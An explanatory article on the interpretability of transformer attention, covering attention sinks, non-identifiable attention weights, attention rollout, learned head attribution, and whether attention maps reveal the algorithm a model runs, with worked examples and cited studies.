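In most language models, much of the attention goes to the first token, whatever it is. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured almost 80% on a typical prompt in Llama 405B, where the first token is a marker for the beginning of the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little to the meaning or the task.

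The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when there is nothing useful to read, and a token with a very short value vector is a harmless place to put them. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the beginning marker, which has the shortest value vector in their example, and so adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that sinks are necessary, using tasks of this kind, in which a head should act only after a trigger.

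Training experiments support the explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token an independent weight between 0 and 1. Without the requirement that weights sum to 1, models had no sinks and predicted text about as well as models with softmax. Restoring the requirement brought the sinks back.

Barbero and colleagues add that sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens too thoroughly. Each attention layer blends information from several positions, so after many layers the vectors at different positions can become hard to tell apart. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model when they removed the beginning marker. This is imperfect evidence, because a model trained with the marker may behave oddly without it for other reasons.

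An attention sink can make a head appear to follow the intended algorithm when it doesn't, or hide that it does. In "a b c d = d c b a", with no beginning marker, the first token is "a". An idle head that always attends to the first token would produce a bright cell in row 8, where the mirror rule predicts one. In row 5, a head might put 0.8 on "a" and 0.15 on "d" and still copy "d" if "a" has a tiny value vector.

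Leaving out the first column and rescaling the rest would raise the share of "d" from 0.15 to 0.75. However, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found sinks at other tokens in 11 model families. These form in the middle layers, when feed-forward networks turn a token's vector towards the direction of the main sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes the output.

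Some newer architectures reduce sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (*Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, 2025) multiply each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, so a head can write almost nothing without needing a sink. In their model with 15 billion parameters, this cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. According to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026), Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses such gates and also replaces softmax attention with a fixed-size running memory in 69 of its 93 layers. Those layers have no ordinary attention map to inspect. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect of gating in their experiments, but their models had only about a million parameters.

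Another approach gives each head an artificial sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the artificial sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. One remedy may not work in every case, because sinks can arise in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the parts of GPT-2 that produce its sink and notes that other models that lack one or another of those parts still have sinks.

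Gated models should have cleaner attention maps, but the weights also leave out the gate. If the gate is nearly closed, the head contributes almost nothing, even when the attention weight is high.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head's value vectors have only one dimension, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) give an output of 2, and so do (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Nothing later in the model can distinguish these two sets of weights, although the first is nearly uniform and the second is concentrated on the middle token.

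Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can often produce the same output. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors f(x) for all n tokens, and let a be one position's attention weights. The head's output is aT. Adding any ã with ãT = 0 to a leaves the output unchanged, and if the entries of ã sum to 0 and are small enough, a + ã is still a valid set of weights. When value vectors have d dimensions, there are at least n − d − 1 independent changes of this kind. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so with 128 tokens there are at least 63.

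They therefore split the weights into a part that affects the output and a part that T cancels, and call the first effective attention. In BERT, raw and effective attention differed more as texts got longer. The middle-layer peak on the separator token disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found using vector lengths. However, effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares. Naim and Asher designed their efficient attention to avoid this problem.

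*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition that counts alternative weights only if the head could produce them from its own queries and keys. This requirement resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights set by hand.

The result also applies to only one input at a time. If the first value in the example changes from 1 to 5 and both sets of weights stay the same, the outputs become 3.2 and 2.4. Two sets of weights that give the same output on one input can therefore give different outputs on another, which matters for judging whether a model runs an algorithm. For a four-letter reversal with 64-dimensional value vectors, other weights can give the same output only if the vectors happen to be linearly dependent. With fifty letters, the full sequence has 101 tokens, and such weights always exist for the later positions.

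### Mixing across layers

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT, as a measure of how far layers mix information between positions. A token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. Even so, a simple learned transformation could identify the original token from the final vector 93% of the time. A vector in a late layer can therefore still be recognisable as "d" when most of its content comes from other tokens.

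Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input tokens. It averages the attention maps of all heads in a layer, adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers:

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁, with Âₗ = ½(mean over heads of Aₗ + I)

Halving makes each row sum to 1 again. The entry of R for positions i and j is the sum, over all paths from token j to position i, of the product of the weights along each path.

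The alternative method for reversing strings without repeated letters shows why this can help. In that method, each input letter first stores the letter before it. In this example, the model has just written "d" and must now write "c". The table gives invented attention weights for a two-layer model and includes only three positions, which are the input "c", the input "d" and the written "d".

| Reading position | Input "c" | Input "d" | Written "d" |
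|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, input "c" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, input "d" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, written "d" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, written "d" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, the written "d" attends mostly to the input "d", although what it needs there is the stored "c". After adding the identity and halving, its layer-2 row becomes (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). The three rows of layer 1 become (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The rollout score for "c" is then

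0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.24

Most of this comes from the middle term, the path through the input "d". The same calculation gives about 0.27 for the input "d" and 0.50 for the written "d". Rollout raises "c" from 0.1 to 0.24 but still ranks it last, even though "c" is the only letter that determines the answer.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared each word's score with the effect of blanking the word out. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing, reached 0.69. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients instead, no method exceeded 0.14.

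Rollout has most of the gaps described above. It ignores value vectors and feed-forward layers, and because it never uses negative numbers, a head that suppresses a token adds to that token's score. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) point out in *In Transformer We Trust?* that rollout also gives the same map whichever answer is being explained. The identity matrix does account for residual connections, although they write that rollout ignores them. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) offers an alternative that gives a different map for each class by combining gradients with relevance scores passed back through the network.

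Sinks are a particular problem for rollout in language models. Suppose every position puts half its attention weight on the first token in each of 12 layers. After rollout adds the identity matrix, each layer moves a quarter of the remaining score to the first token. That score stays there because the first token can attend only to itself. After 12 layers, 0.75¹², or about 3%, is left for all other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the causal mask alone biases rollout towards early tokens, and recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

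Barbero and colleagues provide some theoretical support for multiplying attention along paths. They prove that the sensitivity of a final vector to an input token is at most a similar sum over paths, multiplied by a constant that grows with depth. This is an upper limit, so a high sum doesn't guarantee any influence. The proof also holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect a token has on the output by changing those weights.

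### Learning how much each head counts

If heads differ so much in what they do with the tokens they read, one remedy is to measure how much each head's attention is worth. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method called AT2. It scores a piece of the input, s, as

score(s) = Σ θₕ · Attnₕ(s)

The sum runs over all heads in all layers, Attnₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to s while the model writes its response, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. The coefficients are fitted so that the scores predict how the probability of the model's original response changes when random parts of the input are hidden (ablated). Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new response needs no further ablations.

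On summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini, AT2 was about as accurate as a method that performs a substantial number of fresh ablations for every response. It also beat gradients and a plain average of all heads, which did especially badly for Phi-3.5-Mini. Coefficients learned on a general dataset worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. The same held for tracing a reasoning model's final answers back to its intermediate reasoning.

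In one example, Phi-3.5-Mini is given a report of an American football game and asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. A plain average mixes all the heads together, whereas AT2 can rely on the useful ones.

AT2 shows that attention weights, once calibrated against ablations, contain a good deal of information about which tokens influence a response. But AT2 gives each head one coefficient for all inputs, even though a head like the one in Gemma 7B may act on one token and do nothing on the next. In the field goal example, AT2 can show that the model used the three distances, but not how it found the smallest.

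### Explaining where a head looks

The methods so far take the attention weights as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, ask why a head attended to one token and not another. They work at Anthropic and studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first break the vector at each position into features, directions that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the two vectors, so it can be written as a sum over pairs of features:

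score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ) + remaining terms

Here fᵢ is a feature at the reading position, gⱼ is a feature at the position being read, and aᵢ and bⱼ are their strengths. The remaining terms cover constants and what the features don't capture. The largest terms, called QK attributions, show which properties made the head attend to that position. A separate calculation estimates how much each head contributes to the link between two features, so researchers know which heads to examine.

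For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Knowing that it attended to "Sally" explains little. The QK attributions suggest that the relevant heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" in these heads' attention calculation, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

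The method explains the scores before the softmax, not the final weights. A token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, and finding out which of those mattered still requires manual inspection. The features miss some of the information in the vectors, and in some examples this hid earlier steps of the computation.

Kamath and colleagues studied a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. The obvious procedure is to add the two numbers and compare the result with 23, but they found no clear evidence that the model did this. At "23", the model had a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, and certain heads matched this feature against the "5" in the sum. The attention map shows attention from "23" to "5", which one might also expect if the model had done the addition.

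## Must a correct model attend to the relevant tokens?

High attention on a token is weak evidence about what a model does with it. Missing attention looks more informative, because a model can't use information that never reaches it. For this reason, Spiegel and colleagues treat a complete lack of attention to the relevant tokens as ruling out the correct algorithm. A short argument proves something close to their claim, but the proven version is hard to check from an attention map.

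### The argument for necessity

Suppose two inputs differ only at token k, and their correct outputs at a later position t differ. For example, "a b c d = d c b" and "x b c d = d c b" differ only at position 1, and the correct next letters at position 8 are "a" and "x". Suppose also that a transformer gets both right.

1. Its outputs at t differ, so its final vector at t differs between the two runs.
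2. Before the first layer, only the vector at k differs.
3. Feed-forward networks and normalisation work on each position separately, so they can't create a difference at a position where there was none. The vector at t must have started to differ in an attention layer.
4. Going into that layer, the vector at t was the same in both runs, and so were its queries. If the heads had given zero weight, in both runs, to every position whose vector had changed, their outputs would have been the same too. So t read from some changed position j, with a weight above zero in at least one of the runs.
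5. If j is k, the argument is complete. If not, the vector at j must have started to differ in an earlier layer, and steps 3 and 4 apply to j. There are only so many layers, so the chain ends at k.

A chain of attention steps therefore leads from k to t, and each step has a weight above zero in at least one of the two runs. The exception is when the token is at position t itself, where no attention is needed. Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer with no attention layers can still predict the next token from the current one.

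Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used the same reasoning to find a mechanism. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, a strip of panels that each contained a shape and a letter, and asked questions like "What is the letter inside the star?" The model computed which panel to read at the word "star" but wrote its answer after a later colon, so some heads at the colon had to fetch the panel's location. A search found 16 such heads. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads from reading the text, the model's answer stayed the same in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers.

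The proof fails for networks that have another link between positions. BiLSTMs are one example, and Kimi K3, with its running-memory layers, is another.

### Indirect paths

A token can influence the output through a chain of any heads, layers and intermediate positions. Elhage and colleagues found a simple example, the induction head, in small two-layer models. If a text contains "a b" and later another "a", an induction head at the second "a" attends to "b" and predicts that "b" will follow again. It needn't attend to the first "a", but changing that "a" to "x" would remove the reason for predicting "b". The first "a" has its effect through a head in the previous layer, which copies information about it to the position of "b", where that information becomes part of the key.

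In longer chains, a position may never read most of the relevant tokens directly. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements, each of which affects the final order. Some of the models appear to combine the rearrangements in a tree. In the first layer, each position combines its own rearrangement with the one before. The second layer joins these pairs into fours, and the third joins the fours into eights. Position 8 therefore reads directly from only positions 7, 6 and 4, and the first rearrangement reaches it through positions 2 and 4. By the same rule, position 100 needs to read from only 7 of the 99 positions before it, so most of its attention weights could be near zero even though the model is right.

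To test for such a tree, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement, then restored the original activations in one layer at a time, at all positions up to a chosen point. The deeper the layer, the more positions they had to restore to recover the original answer, which suggests the information had already moved to later positions. These models' attention maps also became sparse and tree-like in later layers. Li and colleagues describe the patterns they looked for as necessary but not sufficient signs of the algorithm, so the real mechanism may be messier.

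A model may also be able to perform the same step in several layers. In another task, Gandikota and colleagues asked for the letter inside each heart, and the model listed several letters separated by commas. To continue from the right place on the strip, the model has to attend from each comma to the letter before it. When they blocked this attention in every layer, the model kept its next answer in only 27.4% of cases and usually wrote the same letter again. Blocking it only in layers 0 to 24 or only in layers 20 to 35 left 96.9% of the answers unchanged. A lack of attention in either range alone would therefore have been poor evidence that the model wasn't using the letter.

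### How little attention counts as none?

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every transformer with softmax attention has the chain that the proof requires, including those that get every answer wrong. "Does not attend" therefore has to mean a weight below some threshold, and it isn't obvious what that threshold should be.

For a single head in the first layer, we can calculate how much a small weight rules out. Let w and w′ be the weights on token k in the two runs, and v and v′ its value vectors. Let u be the weighted average of the value vectors at all other positions. Their scores don't depend on token k, so u is the same in both runs. The head's outputs are (1 − w)u + wv and (1 − w′)u + w′v′, and they differ by

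w(v − u) − w′(v′ − u)

If both weights are 0.01, the difference is 0.01(v − v′), which is small unless the value vectors are very different. So a threshold on the weight alone can't show whether the token matters. Later layers can also magnify a small difference. The models trained in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta et al., 2019) relied on words with little weight.

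Any fixed threshold also becomes harder to meet as inputs get longer. A position that scores 4 while all the others score 0 has a weight of 0.93 among five positions, 0.53 among 50 and only 0.05 among 1,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of positions. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that for any given softmax transformer, changing one earlier token changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n. The constant depends on the model's parameters, so a model can still respond strongly to single tokens at moderate lengths.

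A model can be right even when these weights are tiny. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer by hand that determines whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1. The position that gives the answer reads from the first symbol with weight

eᶜ/(eᶜ + n − 1)

where c is a positive constant. With c = 1 and a string of 1,000 symbols, this is about 0.0027. The answer still depends only on the first symbol, because every other position has a value vector of exactly zero. Chiang and Cholak built another transformer that determines whether the number of 1s is odd, a task called PARITY. Every symbol is relevant to it, and the first layer attends to all of them equally, so in a string of 1,000 each gets about 0.1%. (*A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a later construction that also averages the input with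 equal weights.) Both of Chiang and Cholak's transformers were right on every string they tested, with lengths up to 1,000, although in their basic form the probability of the right answer falls towards one half as strings get longer.

Trained models are less likely to succeed this way, because training rarely produces value vectors of exactly zero. Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to solve PARITY. They did train models on the first-symbol task, but models trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. Models trained on shorter strings gave the first symbol less weight in the long ones. When they multiplied the attention scores by log n to counteract this dilution, the models reached perfect accuracy at every training length. A low weight on a relevant token in a trained model is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove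 that the model ignores the token.

How much attention counts as too little also depends on the measure. Spiegel and colleagues combined attention across layers by rollout and found that when Llama 3.2 wrote the correct letter in a reversal, an average of only 4.55% of its attention fell on the tokens it needed. With a 5% threshold, we would conclude that the model typically ignores the relevant letter when it gets the answer right.

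Some alternatives to softmax avoid part of the problem. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero and keep the weights on the other tokens the same however long the input gets. In such a model, it can be literally true that a head does not attend to a token in a given input.

### Default answers

A token can be relevant to the model's answer even when its attention weight is exactly zero, because the proof guarantees weight in only one of the two runs. Suppose the task is to write 1 if the input contains a 1, and 0 otherwise. In "0 0 0 0 =", every zero is relevant, since changing it to a 1 would change the answer. Suppose also that a head at the equals sign gives each 1 a score of 10, the equals sign itself a score of 5, and each 0 a score of 0. On this input, the equals sign gets 97% of the weight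 and each zero gets less than 1%. If the third symbol becomes a 1, that symbol gets 99%. A model that writes 1 when this head puts most of its weight on a 1, and 0 otherwise, is right on both inputs while barely attending to the zeros.

The zeros still affected the result. The head computed a score for each of them from its key, and the equals sign got most of the weight only because those scores were low. An attention map can't distinguish a token whose low score affected the result from one that makes no difference to the head. Hahn gives a similar example, in which a transformer recognises strings containing only 1s by attending to a 0 if there is one, in which case it rejects the string.

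Trained models also have defaults of this kind. When an induction head finds no earlier copy of the current token, it attends to the first token and does nothing. In some of the models that Li and colleagues trained, early heads attended to rearrangements made up of an odd number of swaps. The model can work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even by counting only these rearrangements, though replacing an even one with an odd one would change the result. In a chain of several steps, one step may have substantial weight only in the first run and the next step only in the second, so neither run's maps show a complete path.

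This loophole is much smaller when a model has to copy from a large alphabet. Spiegel and colleagues used at least 50 different characters in their reversal task. If one letter of a string takes each of 50 values in turn while the others stay fixed, a correct model has to output a different letter each time. If the model didn't read two of those 50 letters at all, the rest of the network would be in the same state in both runs and would output the same letter. So at most one letter can go unread and serve as the default. When all letters are equally likely, that is at most 2% of cases, compared with half when there are only two symbols.

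The 2% limit applies to all heads and all reading positions together. One head might still put almost no weight on 49 of the letters if other heads attend to them. As before, "unread" means a weight too small to have any effect.

### Information available elsewhere

A model may not need to attend to a relevant token if the same information is available elsewhere. Suppose it is given "2 5 3" and writes the running totals 2, 7 and 10. The third total depends on all three inputs, but the model has already written 7 by then, so it can add 3 to 7 without attending to the 2 or the 5.

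The proof doesn't apply here because it requires two valid sequences that differ in only one token. If we change the input 2 to 4 but leave the written totals as they were, the sequence contains a mistake, and it's unclear what the next total should be. If we correct the written totals too, the sequences differ in several places, and the proof guarantees a path from at least one of them, but not necessarily from the input 2. Reversing random letters offers no such shortcut, because "d c b" doesn't help predict the next letter. Missing attention is therefore more informative there than in a task where the model writes out its intermediate results.

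Gandikota and colleagues found redundancy in how a trained model lists letters from the panels of an image. To continue from the right place, the model has to identify which panel the last letter came from. It can look this up in the image at the letter's token position and pass the result to the comma's position, or it can find the letter in the image directly from the comma's position. They blocked each route and counted how often the model's next answer stayed the same.

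| Blocked from reading the image | Next answer kept |
|---|---|
| The letter just written | 91.4% |
| The comma after it | 98.6% |
| Both | 18.2% |

Anyone who blocked only one of these positions would conclude that looking up the letter in the image hardly matters at this stage.

### What a lack of influence rules out

Hahn's proof about PARITY is a sound version of the argument. It applies to hard attention, in which each head reads only from the position with the highest score. He shows that for any such transformer, we can fix a small share of a long input's bits, say 10%, so that the output depends on at most a constant number of the rest, however long the input is. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even but doesn't change the output, so the transformer must be wrong on some inputs. The same method doesn't work for recognising strings made up entirely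 of 1s, because once one bit is fixed to 0, the other bits don't affect the correct answer.

His argument depends on which bits can affect the output, including by changing where a head attends, not on which bits receive attention in one run. The claim about missing attention likewise holds if it is about influence: if changing a token doesn't affect the output through any path, including text the model has already written, then the model isn't running a correct algorithm that depends on that token. A low weight in one attention map isn't enough to show that the token has no effect.

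## Can a model attend to the relevant tokens and not run the algorithm?

A transformer may run the intended algorithm even if its attention weights on the relevant tokens are low, but high weights on those tokens could be evidence that it does. Two studies of how transformers reason treat high weights as evidence of this.

### Maps that match the expected steps

Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, gave small transformers sequences such as "A=1B=2A=", which pair question letters with answers and then repeat one of the questions. Here the model should write "1". They first designed a two-layer transformer that solves the task. Its first layer stores each answer with its question, and its second layer finds the stored question that matches the last one and outputs its answer. They then trained a two-layer model and inspected its attention maps for two sequences.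 In the first layer, high weights copied the final "A" to the last position and "1" to another position. In the second layer, the weight between these two positions was high.

This comparison controls for several other explanations. The pairing of questions and answers changes between sequences, so the model can't rely on memorised pairs. Chen and Zou proved that no one-layer transformer of the kind they study gets every sequence right, and their trained one-layer models did no better than guessing. The two-layer model must therefore combine steps from both layers. The models have no feed-forward networks, which could do part of the computation without it showing in the attention map.

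But another two-layer procedure could produce similar attention maps on two short sequences, and Chen and Zou didn't test whether changing the attention changed the answer. The trained model also matches their design only loosely. When the question was "B", it copied the answer "2" to the start of the sequence, where the other question is.

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, compared Google's Gemma 2 9B with GPT-2 on a simple proof. After three solved examples, both models received the premises "Sterpuses are transparent. Wren is a sterpus" and had to prove "Wren is transparent". Both restated the premises correctly and began the conclusion with "Wren is", but Gemma finished with "transparent" and GPT-2 with "a sterpus". The researchers then scored each token by the attention it received in the first head of the last layer. The high-scoring tokens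 included "transparent", "loud" and "liquid" in Gemma, and "Every" and "is" in GPT-2. They suggest that attention may play a crucial role in logical inference.

This comparison holds only the prompt fixed. Gemma has about 80 times as many parameters as GPT-2, was trained on different data, and had further training to follow instructions. There is also no reason to expect the first head of the last layer to do the same job in both models. And "transparent" appears in the statement to be proved, so a model could complete the proof by copying that word without using either premise.

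A head-by-head comparison fits the copying explanation. Leaving aside the first token, 13 of Gemma's 16 heads attended most to "transparent", the word the model was about to write. In GPT-2, four heads attended most to "ster", the start of the wrong word it was about to write. In both models, the attention indicates which word comes next, but not whether the model derived that word from the premises.

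### One map, many functions

A small example shows why attention to the right tokens can't identify what a model computes. Suppose a model reads two bits, x and y, and must write one bit after an equals sign. At the equals sign, a head gives each bit a weight of 0.5 and reads its value, so the head's output m is the mean of the two bits. The feed-forward network that follows can compute any of these functions from m:

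AND = max(0, 2m − 1)

OR = max(0, 2m) − max(0, 2m − 1)

XOR = max(0, 2m) − 2 · max(0, 2m − 1)

AND is 1 when both bits are 1, OR is 1 when at least one is, and XOR is 1 when the bits differ.

| x | y | Weight on x | Weight on y | m | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
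| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both bits are relevant to all three functions, and the attention map is the same for every function and every input, so even the maps for all four inputs can't show which function the model computes. If the task is XOR and the model computes OR, it attends to the right tokens but gives the wrong output on one of the four inputs, the one with two 1s. If the training data never included that input, the data would not have favored XOR over OR.

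The attention map doesn't show that the answer depends on both bits, x and y. If each value vector also encodes its position, the head's output contains x and y separately. A large enough feed-forward network can then compute any of the 16 functions of two bits, including those that ignore one of them, without changing the attention map.

Chen and Zou studied a model trained to classify sequences by their pattern, so "AAB" and "CCD" are in one class and "ABB" is in another. In the model's first layer, the repeated letters attended to each other. This suggests that the model detects repetition, but the class labels are arbitrary, so a model that had swapped the two labels could have the same first-layer attention map and get every answer wrong. A head can also attend to the right token and lower that token's output score, as the negative heads in GPT-2 small do.

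### One function, two procedures?

A model that computes the right function may do so in more than one way. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One model had ordinary learned attention, while the other had constant attention, which gave both numbers the same weight on every input.

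Both models learned to represent each number a as a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. They used several circles, each with its own k. According to Zhong and colleagues, the two models then processed these points differently.

The model with learned attention ran what they call the Clock algorithm. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to obtain the point at the sum of their angles:

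(cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, cos wa · sin wb + sin wa · cos wb) = (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b))

Each possible answer c gets the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. Attention can do the multiplication because a head multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the input.

With constant attention, the weights can't vary in this way. That model ran the Pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points:

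½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends on a + b. The feed-forward network works out which line it is, using an operation like taking an absolute value, and gives each answer the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the scores small when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The model compensates by combining several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The constant-attention model was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

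Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. The first is how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two input numbers. The responses should be the same in Pizza but usually different in Clock, and their similarity was 99.37% in the constant-attention model and 33.36% in the other. The second is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio should be low for Pizza, and it was 0.17 in the constant-attention model and 0.85 in the other. They also blended learned and constant attention in varying proportions and found sharp transitions between the two algorithms.

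In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the two models run the same algorithm. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained models and grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle. In both models, two dimensions account for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the inputs form a filled disc when plotted in those dimensions. Pizza should produce such a disc because it adds two points on a circle, whereas Clock should produce a ring. The neurons in both models also depend on a − b, which was supposed to be distinctive of Pizza.

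Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the ring can't arise if each neuron responds to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, and the offsets of the two waves follow the same distribution. They report that both conditions nearly always hold in trained networks, and conclude that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that both models may share, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. One group's spacing is 59/15, or about 4, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers four above and below it. Several groups with different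 spacings together identify the correct answer.

The disagreement is partly about which differences between the two models count. Zhong and colleagues found that the models' gradients and output scores differ, but the geometry of their neurons can still be the same. A single description of the procedure might fit both models if it is coarse, but not if it is more detailed.

Attention maps can't establish whether there are one or two algorithms. If there are two, both read the same two numbers but process them differently, and if there is only one, it works with either constant or learned attention. Both sides of the debate rely mainly on gradients, outputs and neuron activations.

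### Wrong answers despite the right attention

A model's wrong answers provide a more direct test. If attention to the relevant tokens were good evidence that a model runs the intended algorithm, that attention would often be missing when the model gets the answer wrong. Comparing right and wrong answers from the same model also avoids the differences in size and training that make Gemma and GPT-2 hard to compare.

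Gong (2026) used the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory, to make this comparison in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*. The model is given a series of letters and must report whether each one matches the target, the letter N places earlier. The intended algorithm is to find the target and compare it with the current letter. Gong tested 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. They did worse as N increased and often reported matches for lures, which are letters that match the current one but are in the wrong place. With N = 2, the typical model reported a match for 79% of lures next to the target and for only 4% of other non-matches.

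To find the heads that carry out the task, Gong ran the model on pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer moved. When a model missed a real match, the five most important heads attended more to one of the target's neighbours than to the target on only 16%, 7% and 8% of misses for N = 2, 3 and 4.

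Gong also trained a classifier to predict the answer from these heads' outputs. On 41 to 57% of misses, the heads had attended to the target, but the classifier predicted the wrong answer. On another 27 to 43%, it predicted the right answer, which the model lost in later layers.

This test of attention is lenient, because the target only has to receive at least as much attention as the letters immediately before and after it. The heads could still put most of their weight elsewhere. In a different kind of error, where models mistook a lure for a match, a neighbour of the target received more attention than the target in 91 to 96% of cases. These heads seem to attend to the current letter wherever it occurred, which on such trials is usually at the lure. Even on non-matches that the models answered correctly, the heads favoured the target only about a quarter of the time.

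Gong next tried to repair the errors and measured the effect with d′, a sensitivity score that is 0 for guessing and rises as a model separates matches from non-matches more clearly. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by a median of 0.05, while removing half of the information about which letters stood at the other positions raised it by 0.60. Removing a random part of the same size had no effect. So most of the damage comes from other letters interfering with the comparison, and sharpening attention does little to prevent it.

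Gong's smallest models are a trained counterpart to the two-bit example. They have one attention layer and no feed-forward network, and their answer is a linear function of the attention output. He proves that such a function can't test whether two letters are equal if the weights are fixed. The reason is the same as for XOR, where a linear function that gives 0 for m = 0 and m = 1 must also give 0 for m = 0.5.

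He then replaced the attention of 720 trained one-layer models with a fixed mixture of the current letter and the target. The resulting attention maps looked nearly ideal, but d′ stayed within 0.07 of zero. With their own attention, the 300 models in the main experiment had averaged a d′ between 2.15 and 2.67. These models detected matches by shifting attention depending on the letters, not always towards the target. With N = 6, 82% of them attended less to the target when it matched.

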